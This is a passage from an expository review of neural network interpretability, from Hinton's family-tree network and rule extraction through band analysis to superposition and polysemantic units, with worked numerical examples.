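| NETtalk | average patterns for 79 letter-sound pairs | vowels, consonants and their subgroups, plus a few single units | most single units |
| Elman, 1990 | average patterns for 29 words | nouns, verbs and their subgroups | single units |
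| Elman, 1991 | paths through the patterns as a sentence unfolds | directions for number and for depth of embedding | single units |

A label on a single unit is more useful than a cluster or a principal component because it points to particular weights. If unit 1 encodes nationality, a researcher knows which connections to change to make the network confuse the two families. A cluster shows only that the network represents some items in similar ways, not which connections are responsible or whether later layers use the similarity. NETtalk's behaviour is some evidence that it used the similarity, since a well-trained network rarely confused a vowel with a consonant. A principal component is more specific than a cluster because it gives a direction along which a researcher can measure the network's activity on new sentences. But it is calculated from how patterns vary across a chosen set of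 examples, which may not match what the network uses.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could find the same clusters in other networks, which is an advantage clusters have over single units. Hinton's figures show the weights of only one family-tree network. He trained a second to test generalisation but doesn't say whether it also had a unit for generation and a unit for branch. The three labels may therefore describe one training run better than what such networks learn in general.

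### How special were the family trees?

Much of the neatness came from the domain. Every English fact has an Italian counterpart, so the 104 questions are 52 questions asked twice. Siblings share parents, so many questions also have a near-copy within the same family. Nobody remarries, and every generation fits on one line. A few rules cover nearly everything, such as this one from Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky's slides for the 2012 lecture: if *x* has mother *y*, and *y* has husband *z*, then *x* has father *z*. In such a domain, people already have words for the properties that best predict the answers. English spelling is much less regular, and few of NETtalk's hidden units had clear labels.

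Hinton also made the task harder by removing every clue from the input that might have suggested the features, so the network had to infer them from the relations alone. The result is therefore good evidence that backpropagation can discover a useful property that nobody supplied. It is much weaker evidence about how often a single unit will be dedicated to such a property.

Later work supports the first point better than the second. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton says he held out four of the 112 triples several times, and the network got two or three of them right each time, a little worse than in the 1986 paper. In 1990, the computer scientist Ross Quinlan used the same trees to test FOIL, a program that learns explicit if-then rules, and found that it could also learn the relations. Alberto Paccanaro and Hinton returned to the problem in 2000 with a method that learns a list of numbers for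 each person and a matrix for each relation. The method made the relations simpler to state mathematically, but a single number in a person's list did not have to mean anything.

### What Hinton has said about it since

In 1986 Hinton presented the network as one way of showing that backpropagation can learn sensible representations, but he did not claim it was the best or only way. He thought the brain was unlikely to learn like this. In slides from 2012 he called the network a "toy example" but used it to make a larger point about concepts. One theory holds that a concept is a set of features, and another that its meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Hinton and colleagues argue that the two theories can be compatible, since the network uses features to store relations. The slides then discuss networks that predict the next word of a text, which also turn each word into learned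 features that interact.

In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, Hinton discusses Boltzmann machines and does not mention the family trees (Hinton, 2024, *Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*). Boltzmann machines learn by comparing how often pairs of units are active together when the network sees data and when it runs on its own. His main example is a network that interprets a line drawing as a solid object. Its units have clear meanings, such as a line in the picture or an edge in space, but he describes connecting them by hand to explain the idea.

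Hinton returned to the earlier network in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025. The abstract calls it a "tiny language model from 1985" and describes today's large language models as its descendants. It also says the model was small enough that one could see what features it learned and how they interacted. The 1986 paper supports the claim about features for about half of the person units but says little about how the features interacted. If the network was readable because it was tiny, its much larger descendants could work on the same principle and still be opaque.

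## How did researchers try to explain trained networks before deep learning?

By 1990, both supporters and critics of connectionism had noticed that trained networks were hard to explain. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, both supporters, wrote in 1989 that anyone who opens up a network or a brain sees only "a big pile of goo". Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* quotes the remark and calls the difficulty a serious problem for connectionist research as a whole.

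In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) ranked opacity as the most serious limitation of connectionist networks. By opacity, he meant that nothing outside a network can access the knowledge in its weights. He suspected that brains had never solved this problem either, and that some parts of the brain merely form rough models of other parts from their behavior.

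Minsky also thought that opacity would limit learning. Learning requires identifying which parts of a system contributed to a success, which is difficult when no part can be separated from the rest. He therefore expected uniform distributed networks to fail on larger problems unless something pushed them towards simpler and more local representations. Far larger networks have since solved problems that he thought such networks could not solve. Either he was wrong about the limit, or training creates some of this local structure without a special mechanism.

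Psychologists worried that if a network makes the same mistakes as a child and nobody can say why, there are two things to explain instead of one. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, thought they could provide a few general principles that apply in many domains. But he agreed that they are a poor way to clarify an existing theory, since they "do not clarify theoretical ideas, they obscure them" (quoted in Dawson and Medler's 1996 *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*). Goldsmith (1998) traces Seidenberg's position to Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which organise experimental data, and explanatory ones. A psychologist who wants only general principles may not need to read any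 particular network, but such principles would not explain why a particular network produced "membled".

A few researchers were prepared to give up on interpreting trained networks. Robinson, writing about brain function in 1992, thought "we may have to accept the inexplicable nature of mature networks". Blank (1999), in *Radical Artificial Intelligence*, went further and proposed that researchers explain how a network developed instead of how it works. He argued that for complex problems, there may be no description of the solution more abstract than the solution itself. Berkeley had objected that this would produce only black boxes, which might be useful as technology but would be sterile as science.

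### Which units does a network need?

Mozer and Smolensky's own response was to make networks smaller. They defined the relevance of a unit as the error that the network makes without it minus the error that it makes with it:

relevance of *i* = *E*(without *i*) − *E*(with *i*)

Suppose a network has four on-off inputs, A, B, C and D, and should respond when A and B are both on, or when all four are off. One hidden unit detects the first condition and another detects the second. Of the 16 possible input combinations, four have both A and B on and only one has everything off, so the network makes four errors without the first unit and one without the second. These error counts are the units' relevances, and they differ because the first unit handles a general rule and the second an exception.

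To measure relevance directly, a researcher has to run all the examples again for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky used a faster estimate. They imagined a gate α on each unit that multiplies the activation it sends out, so that a gate of 1 leaves the unit as it is and a gate of 0 removes it. Backpropagation can compute how quickly the error would grow if each gate began to close:

relevance of *i* ≈ −∂*E*/∂αᵢ = *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ δⱼ

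One backward pass per example gives this number for every unit. For this purpose they measured error as the plain difference between desired and actual output, because with squared error the slope shrinks towards zero as the network learns, and every unit would end up looking irrelevant. The program removes the least relevant unit, trains the network further and repeats the process.

It has to recompute the relevances after each removal because two units can do the same job, and the network may still work after losing one of them but not both. Weight decay tends to produce such pairs, as Hinton had noticed in his family-tree work.

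Segee (1991) applied the pruning procedure to networks that learned the sine function, then set each weight to zero in turn. The unpruned networks tolerated this damage no better than the pruned ones, despite having many more weights. Segee also found it unnecessary to keep a separate relevance estimate for each unit.

A relevance of 4 predicts how much damage losing a unit would cause, but it doesn't show what the unit stands for. The two units in the example above have labels only because the example specifies what each one detects. Pruning leaves a researcher with fewer units to interpret, but interpreting them still requires another method.

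### Turning a network into rules

One method was rule extraction, which converts a trained network into if-then statements. *Hybrid Neural Systems* (Wermter and Sun, 2000) describes the usual approach, in which a program finds, for each unit, the boundary between inputs that switch it on and inputs that do not, then restates that boundary as a rule.

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik made the task easier by starting from rules. Their system KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network) builds a network from an expert's rules, adjusts its weights and thresholds by training on examples, and then extracts a corrected set of rules. For "X if P and Q and not R", it creates a unit X with weights of 4 from P and Q and −4 from R, and a threshold of 6. The net input is 8 when P and Q are on and R is off, and at most 4 otherwise, so before training the unit follows the rule exactly.

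Suppose that, after training, a unit has four inputs with weights of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9, three more with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 12. These figures are invented, but the extraction procedure is Towell and Shavlik's:

1. Sort the weights into groups of similar size and replace each weight by its group's average. This gives four weights of 5 and three of 0.2.
2. Discard any group that can never change the result. Two of the large inputs give 10, and the small ones add at most 0.6, so the unit stays off. Three large inputs give 15 and switch it on without help. The small group can go.
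3. Adjust the thresholds by further training, with the weights held fixed.
4. Write down what remains, which here is "on if at least three of these four inputs are on".

Rules of the form "at least *M* of these *N*" are much shorter than ordinary ones. "At least three of four" would otherwise take four separate rules, one for each set of three, and "at least five of ten" would take 252. Minsky similarly criticizes logic because its standard notation turns "at least two of A, B, C and D are true" into a string of six pairs, which hides how simple the statement is.

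Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier tested KBANN on 106 short stretches of bacterial DNA, half of which contained a promoter, the place where a cell starts to copy a gene. They tested each stretch on a network trained on the other 105. KBANN made 4 errors, compared with 8 for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. In 1993 Towell and Shavlik reported that the rules they extracted were nearly as accurate as the networks themselves.

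The rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted are readable because the hidden units are named after terms in the expert's rules. They had to assume that training does not greatly change what a unit stands for. An ordinary network begins with random weights, so its hidden units have no names, and the same procedure would give rules such as "unit 17 is on if at least three of units 2, 5, 8 and 9 are on".

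Mark Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN describes a trained network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, without examining the hidden units. It uses the network to label examples, then chooses the question that best separates the resulting classes. If too few real examples reach a branch, it generates more inputs that fit the branch and labels them with the network too. The user can limit the tree's size in advance.

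A decision tree extracted from a trained network can be scored on accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, and on fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network. If a network is right on 90% of cases in a two-class task and the tree agrees with it on 90%, the tree's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. At 100%, the tree would disagree with the network only when the network was wrong, so it would reproduce none of the network's mistakes. Even perfect fidelity on the test cases would not show whether the network applies the tree's questions internally.

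In the 1999 debate to which Blank contributed, Joachim Diederich reviewed how well rule extraction worked. Methods that examine a network unit by unit had produced good rules on standard tests, while methods that use only its outputs had generally done worse. But Golea had shown that finding the shortest set of ordinary rules for a trained network is hard in the worst case, and that one of Craven and Shavlik's algorithms could take more than polynomial time. Finding the best "*M* of *N*" rule is hard even for a single-layer network. These results do not rule out good approximations, but even the shortest set of rules may be too long to read.

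Diederich also saw a consequence for the dispute about the English past tense. If a program could quickly turn any network into an equivalent set of rules, it would be nearly impossible to tell from a speaker's behaviour whether the speaker had a network or a set of rules.

### Bands in a logic network

In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues returned to analyzing the hidden units themselves. They used 576 short logical arguments that William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had devised, each with two premises and a conclusion, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The network had to classify each argument by type and as valid or invalid. It had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and 3 output units. Two of the inputs encoded the connective ("or", "if … then" or "not both … and"), and the rest encoded the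 letters and whether each was negated.

The hidden and output units were "value units", which respond most strongly to one particular net input *μ* and less to anything above or below it:

activation = e^(−π(*net* − *μ*)²)

After training, the researchers froze the weights, presented all 576 arguments again, and recorded each hidden unit's activation for each one. They plotted each unit's activations as dots along a separate line, moving the dots up or down at random so that they would not hide one another. For many units, the dots fell into separate bands. The researchers then looked for features that the arguments in a band shared, either an input that had the same value throughout or two inputs that always agreed or always differed.

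Hidden unit 8, which Berkeley uses as the clearest case, had three bands of equal size:

| Band of unit 8 | Arguments | Mean activation | The two connective inputs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | "if … then" |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | "not both … and" |

An example with invented weights shows how one unit can carry a three-way distinction. Suppose the unit's net input starts 0.03 above *μ*, and its weights are 0.22 from the first connective input, −1.09 from the second, and nearly zero from all the others. The net input is then 1.06 below *μ* for "or", 0.84 below for "if … then" and 0.25 above for "not both". The formula gives activations of about 0.03, 0.11 and 0.82. Someone who checked only whether the unit was on or off would probably miss the difference between bands A and B.

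The label is accurate, but the network did not have to learn much for it to apply, because two of the inputs already encoded the connective explicitly.

Hidden unit 3 was less tidy. Its band A held 456 arguments with activations around 0.00 and no property in common. Berkeley and colleagues often found such bands near zero, and took them to contain whatever the unit did not respond to. Band C had a median activation of 0.99 and held 86 arguments in which the conclusion used the first letter of the first premise and the second premise used the second letter. Band B, with a median of 0.81, held 12 arguments that met these conditions and also had "or" as the connective, a negated first letter, and no negation in the second premise or the conclusion. "Not B or C; C; therefore B" fits this description. No short phrase covers bands B and C, so a label for the unit would have to list them separately.

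### A rule close to modus ponens

The most striking result came from all ten units together. Every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B", which logicians call modus ponens, put the hidden units into the same ten bands. Units 2, 7 and 8 were in their B bands and the other seven in their A bands. Berkeley and colleagues worked out which properties went with this combination and compared them with the textbook rule:

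| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| the connective is "if … then" | yes | yes |
| the first letter is also the letter of the second premise | yes | yes |
| the second letter is also the letter of the conclusion | yes | yes |
| the first letter and the second premise are both negated or both not | yes | yes |
| the second letter and the conclusion are both negated or both not | yes | no |

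Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the limited set of training arguments, which the network could classify without it. The conditions in the last column also fit the invalid argument "If A then B; A; therefore not B", so the network might accept it. Someone could test this prediction, but Berkeley does not mention doing so.

Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997), in *PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations*, concluded that the inside of a trained network can closely resemble a classical symbolic theory, and that this theory is more than an implementation of an existing one. The second conclusion contradicts Fodor and Pylyshyn, but the modus ponens result supports it only weakly, because the rule was already in every logic textbook and the network's version differs only by leaving something out.

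### Do the bands depend on the units?

Dawson and Medler report that Berkeley and colleagues did not find banding to be typical of networks with the usual S-shaped units. Nearly all other connectionists used these units, so this greatly limited the method.

S-shaped units can also produce bands. With the invented weights above, an S-shaped unit centred on the same point would also have three levels of activation, about 0.26, 0.30 and 0.56. Any unit that depends on only a few on-off inputs will have a few separate levels. The bands blur together when many inputs contribute, each by a different amount.

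A single value unit can detect whether two inputs are equal. Suppose it has a weight of 1 from one on-off input and −1 from another, with *μ* set to 0. When the inputs are equal, their contributions cancel and the activation is 1. When they differ, it is 0.04. No single S-shaped unit can do this, because the net inputs for "both on" and "both off" add up to the same total as those for the two unequal cases, so the equal cases can't both be higher than the unequal ones. A network of S-shaped units has to spread the comparison over several hidden units. Logic problems depend on whether letters match, so value units probably suited this task unusually well.

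### Mushrooms and families

Dawson and Medler applied the method to a larger set of 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species. Each description listed 21 features, such as odour and the colour of the stalk. A network with only four hidden units learned to classify all of them as edible or not.

Four combinations of bands covered all 4,208 edible mushrooms. In the first, which covered 4,064 of them, every hidden unit was in its lowest band. Three of the units responded mainly to signs of poison, so the network classified these mushrooms as edible because they lacked such signs. Each of the other three combinations covered 48 mushrooms that resembled poisonous ones, and classifying these as edible required a positive signal from hidden unit 0, which responded to certain edible kinds. This account of the network's decisions is short, and it is complete for the mushrooms the network was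 trained on.

The individual bands were much harder to summarise. Hidden unit 2 had at least eleven. The description of one begins with ten properties that all its mushrooms share, including a white veil and a tapering stalk, and continues with a chain of conditions. For example, if the mushroom has bruises, it smells of almond or anise, and if not, it smells foul or musty. Some of these properties may have no influence on the unit. If nearly all the mushrooms in the data have white veils, nearly every band will share that property, even if the unit has no weight from the veil inputs. The method finds what the examples in a band have in common, but a researcher still has to check the weights to find out why they fall in that band.

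In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) used a version of Hinton's family trees task with six families instead of two. Their network had six hidden units and learned to answer all 312 questions. Unlike Hinton, they gave the network a code for each person that already specified family, sex and generation, so it had less to learn.

Two hidden units represented the family. The other four had bands that mostly corresponded to mixed groups of questions. When asked for Victoria's father, these four units were in the following bands:

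| Hidden unit | Questions in the same band |
|---|---|
| 1 | 156 that do not ask for an aunt or uncle |
| 2 | 12 that ask for the mother or father of someone in Victoria's position |
| 3 | 36 about the parents of two people in the middle generation, or the spouses of two in the oldest |
| 5 | 156 that ask for a male relative |

No single band identifies Christopher, Victoria's father, but he is the only person who fits all four. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding. In this example, the bands of units 2 and 5 would be enough to identify him, so the code is not uniformly coarse.

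Piercey and Dawson used the network to dispute what Berkeley had concluded from the logic problems. Berkeley had argued that if a symbol is anything that stands for something, then a band with a clear meaning, such as "or", is a symbol, and subsymbols differ less from symbols than people supposed. Piercey and Dawson replied that bands with such simple meanings are rare, and that what matters is how the network combines them. For example, one band of hidden unit 4 contains only questions about family 5, but they argue that if hidden unit 0 were removed, unit 4 alone would not produce the output code for family 5. Unit 4 is therefore only half readable by this report's definition, because the label "family 5" correctly predicts when the unit is in that band but does not by itself predict the effect on the answer.

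### Larger networks

The three networks that researchers explained with band analysis had ten, four and six hidden units. NETtalk already had 80, and the English text it read was much less orderly than a list of logical arguments. To explain a network of that size, researchers had relied on clustering whole patterns of activity.

Part of the difficulty was labour. *Banding Analysis*, a section in the manual for a program that draws the plots, tells the user to choose the bands by hand. This work grows only in proportion to the number of units, and a program could do some of it. The number of possible band combinations grows much faster. Ten units with three bands each have 59,049 combinations, and 80 such units have about 10³⁸. A network will use only a small fraction of these, but in a larger network nearly every input may have its own combination. The logic network was easy to explain because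 a whole class of arguments shared a single one.

The definition of a shared property is also so strict that one exception among thousands of examples removes the property from a band's description. Adding more varied data therefore tends to leave bands with no description at all. The inputs also need to have meanings of their own. Unlike "the odour is foul", "the 214th pixel is dark" is uninformative even if it is true of every picture in a band. In a network with several hidden layers, the inputs to the later layers are themselves units without labels.

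Rule extraction also depends on named inputs, and its search can become unmanageable. A unit with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 possible input patterns, and a unit with 60 has about 10¹⁸. Towell and Shavlik avoided checking every pattern by grouping the weights, but this works well only when the weights fall into a few groups. Frederic Maire's method, which Diederich describes, works backwards from an output through each layer to find the region of inputs that produces it, as accurately as the user wants. It applies to any feedforward network, but it returns a set of many-sided regions in the input space, which a person would still have to describe in words.

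Relevance estimates scale best of the three, since a single backward pass covers every unit. They are also the least informative, because they don't show what the units represent. Sparse autoencoders, a present-day method, start from recorded activations as band analysis did, but use a second network to search for recurring parts.

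## Why does training produce units that nobody can read?

The error that backpropagation reduces depends only on the network's answers. If two networks give the same answers to every input, they have the same error, even if a person can label the hidden units of one and not those of the other. Training can produce either kind, but there are usually many more unreadable networks than readable ones, and under some conditions the unreadable ones also make fewer errors.

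### Rotating the units

The simplest case is a hidden layer of linear units, whose activation equals their net input. If *W* holds the weights into the hidden layer and *V* the weights out of it, the network multiplies its input by *VW*. For any matrix *R* that has an inverse,

*VW* = (*VR*⁻¹)(*RW*)

A network with the weights *RW* and *VR*⁻¹ therefore gives exactly the same outputs, although *R* has mixed its hidden activations.

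Suppose two hidden units stand for "animate" and "plural", and *R* is a rotation by 45 degrees. The new units are then

unit 1 = 0.71 × animate − 0.71 × plural

unit 2 = 0.71 × animate + 0.71 × plural

| Input | "animate" unit | "plural" unit | Mixed unit 1 | Mixed unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| rocks | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

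To recover "animate", the next layer multiplies both mixed units by 0.71 and adds the results. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for "dog" and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for "rocks". The mixing loses no information, but no short phrase describes a unit that responds equally to "dog" and "rocks", or one that is off for both "rock" and "dogs".

Few rotations produce clean units. In two dimensions, a random rotation has an 11% chance of bringing the units within 5 degrees of a clean arrangement. With 100 units, 4,950 independent angles have to be right. The weight decay that Hinton used doesn't favour clean units, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. In the example, two weights of 1 become four weights of size 0.71, and the squares add up to 2 in both cases. A penalty on the sizes of the weights, rather than their squares, would favour the clean version, because the sizes add up to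 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that a layer has a "privileged basis" if something in the network's design makes its individual units special. The layer in the example does not have one, and neither do word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model) or the residual stream of a transformer (the running total that each layer reads and adds to). Without a privileged basis, there is no reason to expect a single unit to mean anything.

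### What an activation function changes

Most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit, so a rotation usually changes the outputs. ReLU, a common choice today, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. It turns the mixed activations for "rocks" from (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71). The next layer computes 0.5 for "animate" and 0.5 for "plural", instead of 0 and 1.

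In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes before the activation function can be undone by another change after it. With linear units, multiplication by any invertible matrix can be undone. With the S-shaped units of the 1980s, only reordering the units can be undone. ReLU units also allow multiplying each unit by a positive number, but neither kind allows changes that mix units.

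They then counted how many units in image-recognition networks matched a concept from a fixed list, and repeated the count after rotating the activations. In a standard network with ReLU, the number fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version without ReLU at the measured layer, and it rose in another network with no activation function at that layer. Networks without an activation function at the measured layer also had far fewer readable units before rotation. So an activation function does seem to align features more closely with single units.

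An activation function doesn't guarantee readable units, however, because it prevents rotation only where it bends. If the network adds 1 to both mixed units, the activations for "rocks" become 0.29 and 1.71, ReLU doesn't change them, and the next layer can subtract the 1s. Elhage and colleagues found that one of their small networks did this whenever possible, because its task didn't need the ReLU. S-shaped units also have a nearly straight stretch. A net input of 0.5 gives an activation of 0.622, and the tangent at the curve's midpoint would give 0.625.

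Even where the activation function is nonlinear, it makes the units differ from other directions but does not determine which features each unit responds to. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another that had started from different random weights. Accuracy dropped by up to about 10 percentage points at most layers when the connection could only reorder and rescale units, but barely dropped when it could mix them freely. The two networks held much the same information but had divided it among their units differently, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found with NETtalk.

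The random starting weights can also leave a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that Lecomte and colleagues showed this can happen even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Two features may start out closest to the same unit, and training may keep them there. As a rough estimate, if each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 units at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit. About five pairs will do so, even though at least 900 units are unused.

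The idea of polysemantic units is older than the word "polysemantic". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that Hinton's 1981 work discussed the possibility, and that neuroscientists call it "mixed selectivity".

### Why broad tuning is accurate

Mixing can also be efficient, as Hinton and colleagues showed with coarse coding. Suppose a dot moves in a straight line across a square with sides of length 1. Each of *n* units has a circular zone of radius *r*, placed at random, and is on when the dot is inside its zone. The pattern of active units changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone. The dot passes through every zone whose centre is within *r* of its path. These centres lie in a strip 1 long and 2*r* wide, so there are about 2*rn* of them, and the pattern changes about 4*rn* times.

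With 1,000 units and a radius of 0.05, the code changes 200 times as the dot crosses. With a radius of 0.1, it changes 400 times. If the units had separate zones instead, they would form a grid of about 32 by 32, and the dot would produce only 32 different codes on its way across.

With *k* properties instead of two, the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions, so the number of centres inside it, and therefore the accuracy, is proportional to *n* *r*ᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. It also multiplies the volume of each zone by 2⁶ = 64, so the label of a single unit becomes 64 times as vague.

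The gain comes from using units that would otherwise be idle. A unit that is on with probability *p* carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information on average. This is 1 bit if the unit is on half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it is on 1% of the time. A scheme with one unit for each small zone leaves nearly all its units off.

Coarse coding needs sparse items. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a zone should be about as wide as the distance between items that are present together. If the items are so dense that finely tuned units would already be on half the time, broader zones make the code worse. The code must also have the right effects on later units. Neighbouring items have similar patterns and so similar effects, which usually suits spatial tasks but is a problem for words, because "cat" and "cap" share most of their letters but none of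 their meaning.

### Units that stand for sets of words

The 1986 chapter shows that shared units can also work for words. Its example network has a layer for letters, a middle layer, and a layer for features of meaning. Each middle unit responds to a set of *w* words, and each word activates *u* middle units. An active middle unit excites every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. A feature switches on only if all *u* active units excite it.

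The word's own features always pass this test. Another feature passes by mistake if every one of the *u* sets happens to contain some other word that has it. If a proportion *p* of all words have the feature, the chance that none of the other *w* − 1 words in a set has it is (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹. The chance of a false positive is therefore

*f* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

| Proportion of words with the feature, *p* | Words per unit, *w* | Active units per word, *u* | Chance of a false positive, *f* |
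|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 400 | 100 | 0.16 |

When features are rare, the units can be very unspecific. In the third row, the network has only half as many middle units as there are words, and errors are still negligible. But a full label for one unit would be a list of 200 words. The last row halves the number of units again, and the code stops working.

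The chapter's 20-word network had 30 meaning features, each with a 0.2 chance of belonging to a word. By the formula, with *w* and *u* both at 5, each word would switch on an average of 24 × 0.07 ≈ 1.7 wrong features. But the trained network made almost no errors, because training adjusted individual weights to remove frequent errors and the meaning units influenced one another. After those adjustments, the simple rule for which features a middle unit excites no longer described the weights.

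The network had 20 middle units, enough for one per word, so a shortage of units can't explain why the words shared them. With one unit per word, removing a unit would have wiped out a word and caused 500 failures in 10,000 tests. With shared units, the chapter reports 140. The shared code is more robust, but removing a unit reveals less about what it does.

Hinton and colleagues also damaged the network by adding noise to every connection of the middle layer, which lowered its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When they retrained it with a few words left out, it improved on those words too, although the pairings were arbitrary and the other words carried no information about the omitted ones. All the words share the same weights, so retraining on some words partly restored the others.

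### More features than units

The simplest explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation. The onion network's representation was distributed but had no superposition, because it had ten units for its ten microfeatures.

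Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share one unit. Each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the other. The first feature adds 1 to the unit and the second subtracts 1. One output takes the positive part of the result and the other takes the negative part. Both outputs are right unless both features are on, when the features cancel out and the network misses both. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected number of errors is 2*p*². If the unit represented only the first feature, the network would miss the second whenever it was on, so the expected number of errors would be *p*. Sharing the unit therefore reduces the expected number of errors from 0.1 to 0.02 when *p* is 0.1, but makes no difference when *p* is 0.5.

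The sharing depends on the nonlinear output. The best linear readout leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such codes. Their networks compress a list of features into a smaller hidden layer and then try to restore it:

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of features, *W* contains one direction for each feature, and *b* is a constant added to each output. One experiment used five features of different importance and two hidden units. When the features were nearly always on, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

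The table shows how an idealised pentagon works for features that are either 0 or 1. The readings are correct because each direction is a fifth longer than shown, which multiplies the overlaps by 1.45, and the constant *b* then subtracts 0.45.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Overlap with A | Reading when only A is on | Reading when A and C are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
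| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is on, the subtraction cancels the small positive overlaps, ReLU removes the negative ones, and the output is exact. When A and C are on together, the network outputs B, which is absent, and neither A nor C. Feldman had described the same kind of cross-talk in a memory where 1 and 4 together looked like 2. Two or more of the five features are on in only 8% of cases if each is on 10% of the time, but in 81% of cases if each is on half the time.

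Unit 1 responds to all five features and unit 2 to four of them. Rotating the pentagon can't line up every feature direction with its own end of an axis, because there are five directions and two axes have only four ends. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, some units must be polysemantic whenever there are more features than units.

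These hidden layers are linear, so their representations could also rotate freely relative to the units. To separate the two effects, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five units. When the features were on at least half the time, each unit represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, more units became polysemantic. When the features were on less than about 4% of the time, a pair of units represented each feature. Five units form ten pairs, so each unit helped represent four features.

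In a larger network that computed absolute values, many polysemantic units had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a unit most strongly would give it a clear label, but the label would fail at lower activations.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere replicated the basic results, and Elhage and colleagues print their comments. Redwood also found that the amount of mixing depends on the activation function. Its follow-up, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), describes how features share a limited number of dimensions. Each feature uses some capacity, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each of the five features gets two fifths of a dimension, for a total of two.

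Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many features can be on at once while such a network still identifies them correctly. With *d* units and *n* features whose directions are suitably spread out, the limit is on the order of *d*/log *n* for almost all combinations and √*d* for every possible combination. For 1,000 units and 100,000 features, the limits are about 87 and 32, ignoring constant factors. A layer can therefore represent far more features than it has units, as long as few are on at a time.

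The neat shapes have held up less well, as Elhage and colleagues expected. They had mostly studied features that occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) used the words of internet texts, many of which tend to occur together. Overlap between such features can help, because one active feature strengthens the reading of others that usually occur with it. The trained networks arranged the words in clusters of related meaning and in cycles. Both resemble structures found in real language models. If large models do the same, some of their mixed units may combine related features and be easier to describe than the pentagon suggests.

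Networks may not compute in superposition as readily as they store features in it. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 hidden units that had to apply ReLU to 100 features. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues then traced this advantage to unintended mixing of the features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handled only half the features. When they penalised large errors more heavily, the network learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven units and each unit contributed to ten to twelve features. The choice of error measure can therefore determine whether training produces mixed units.

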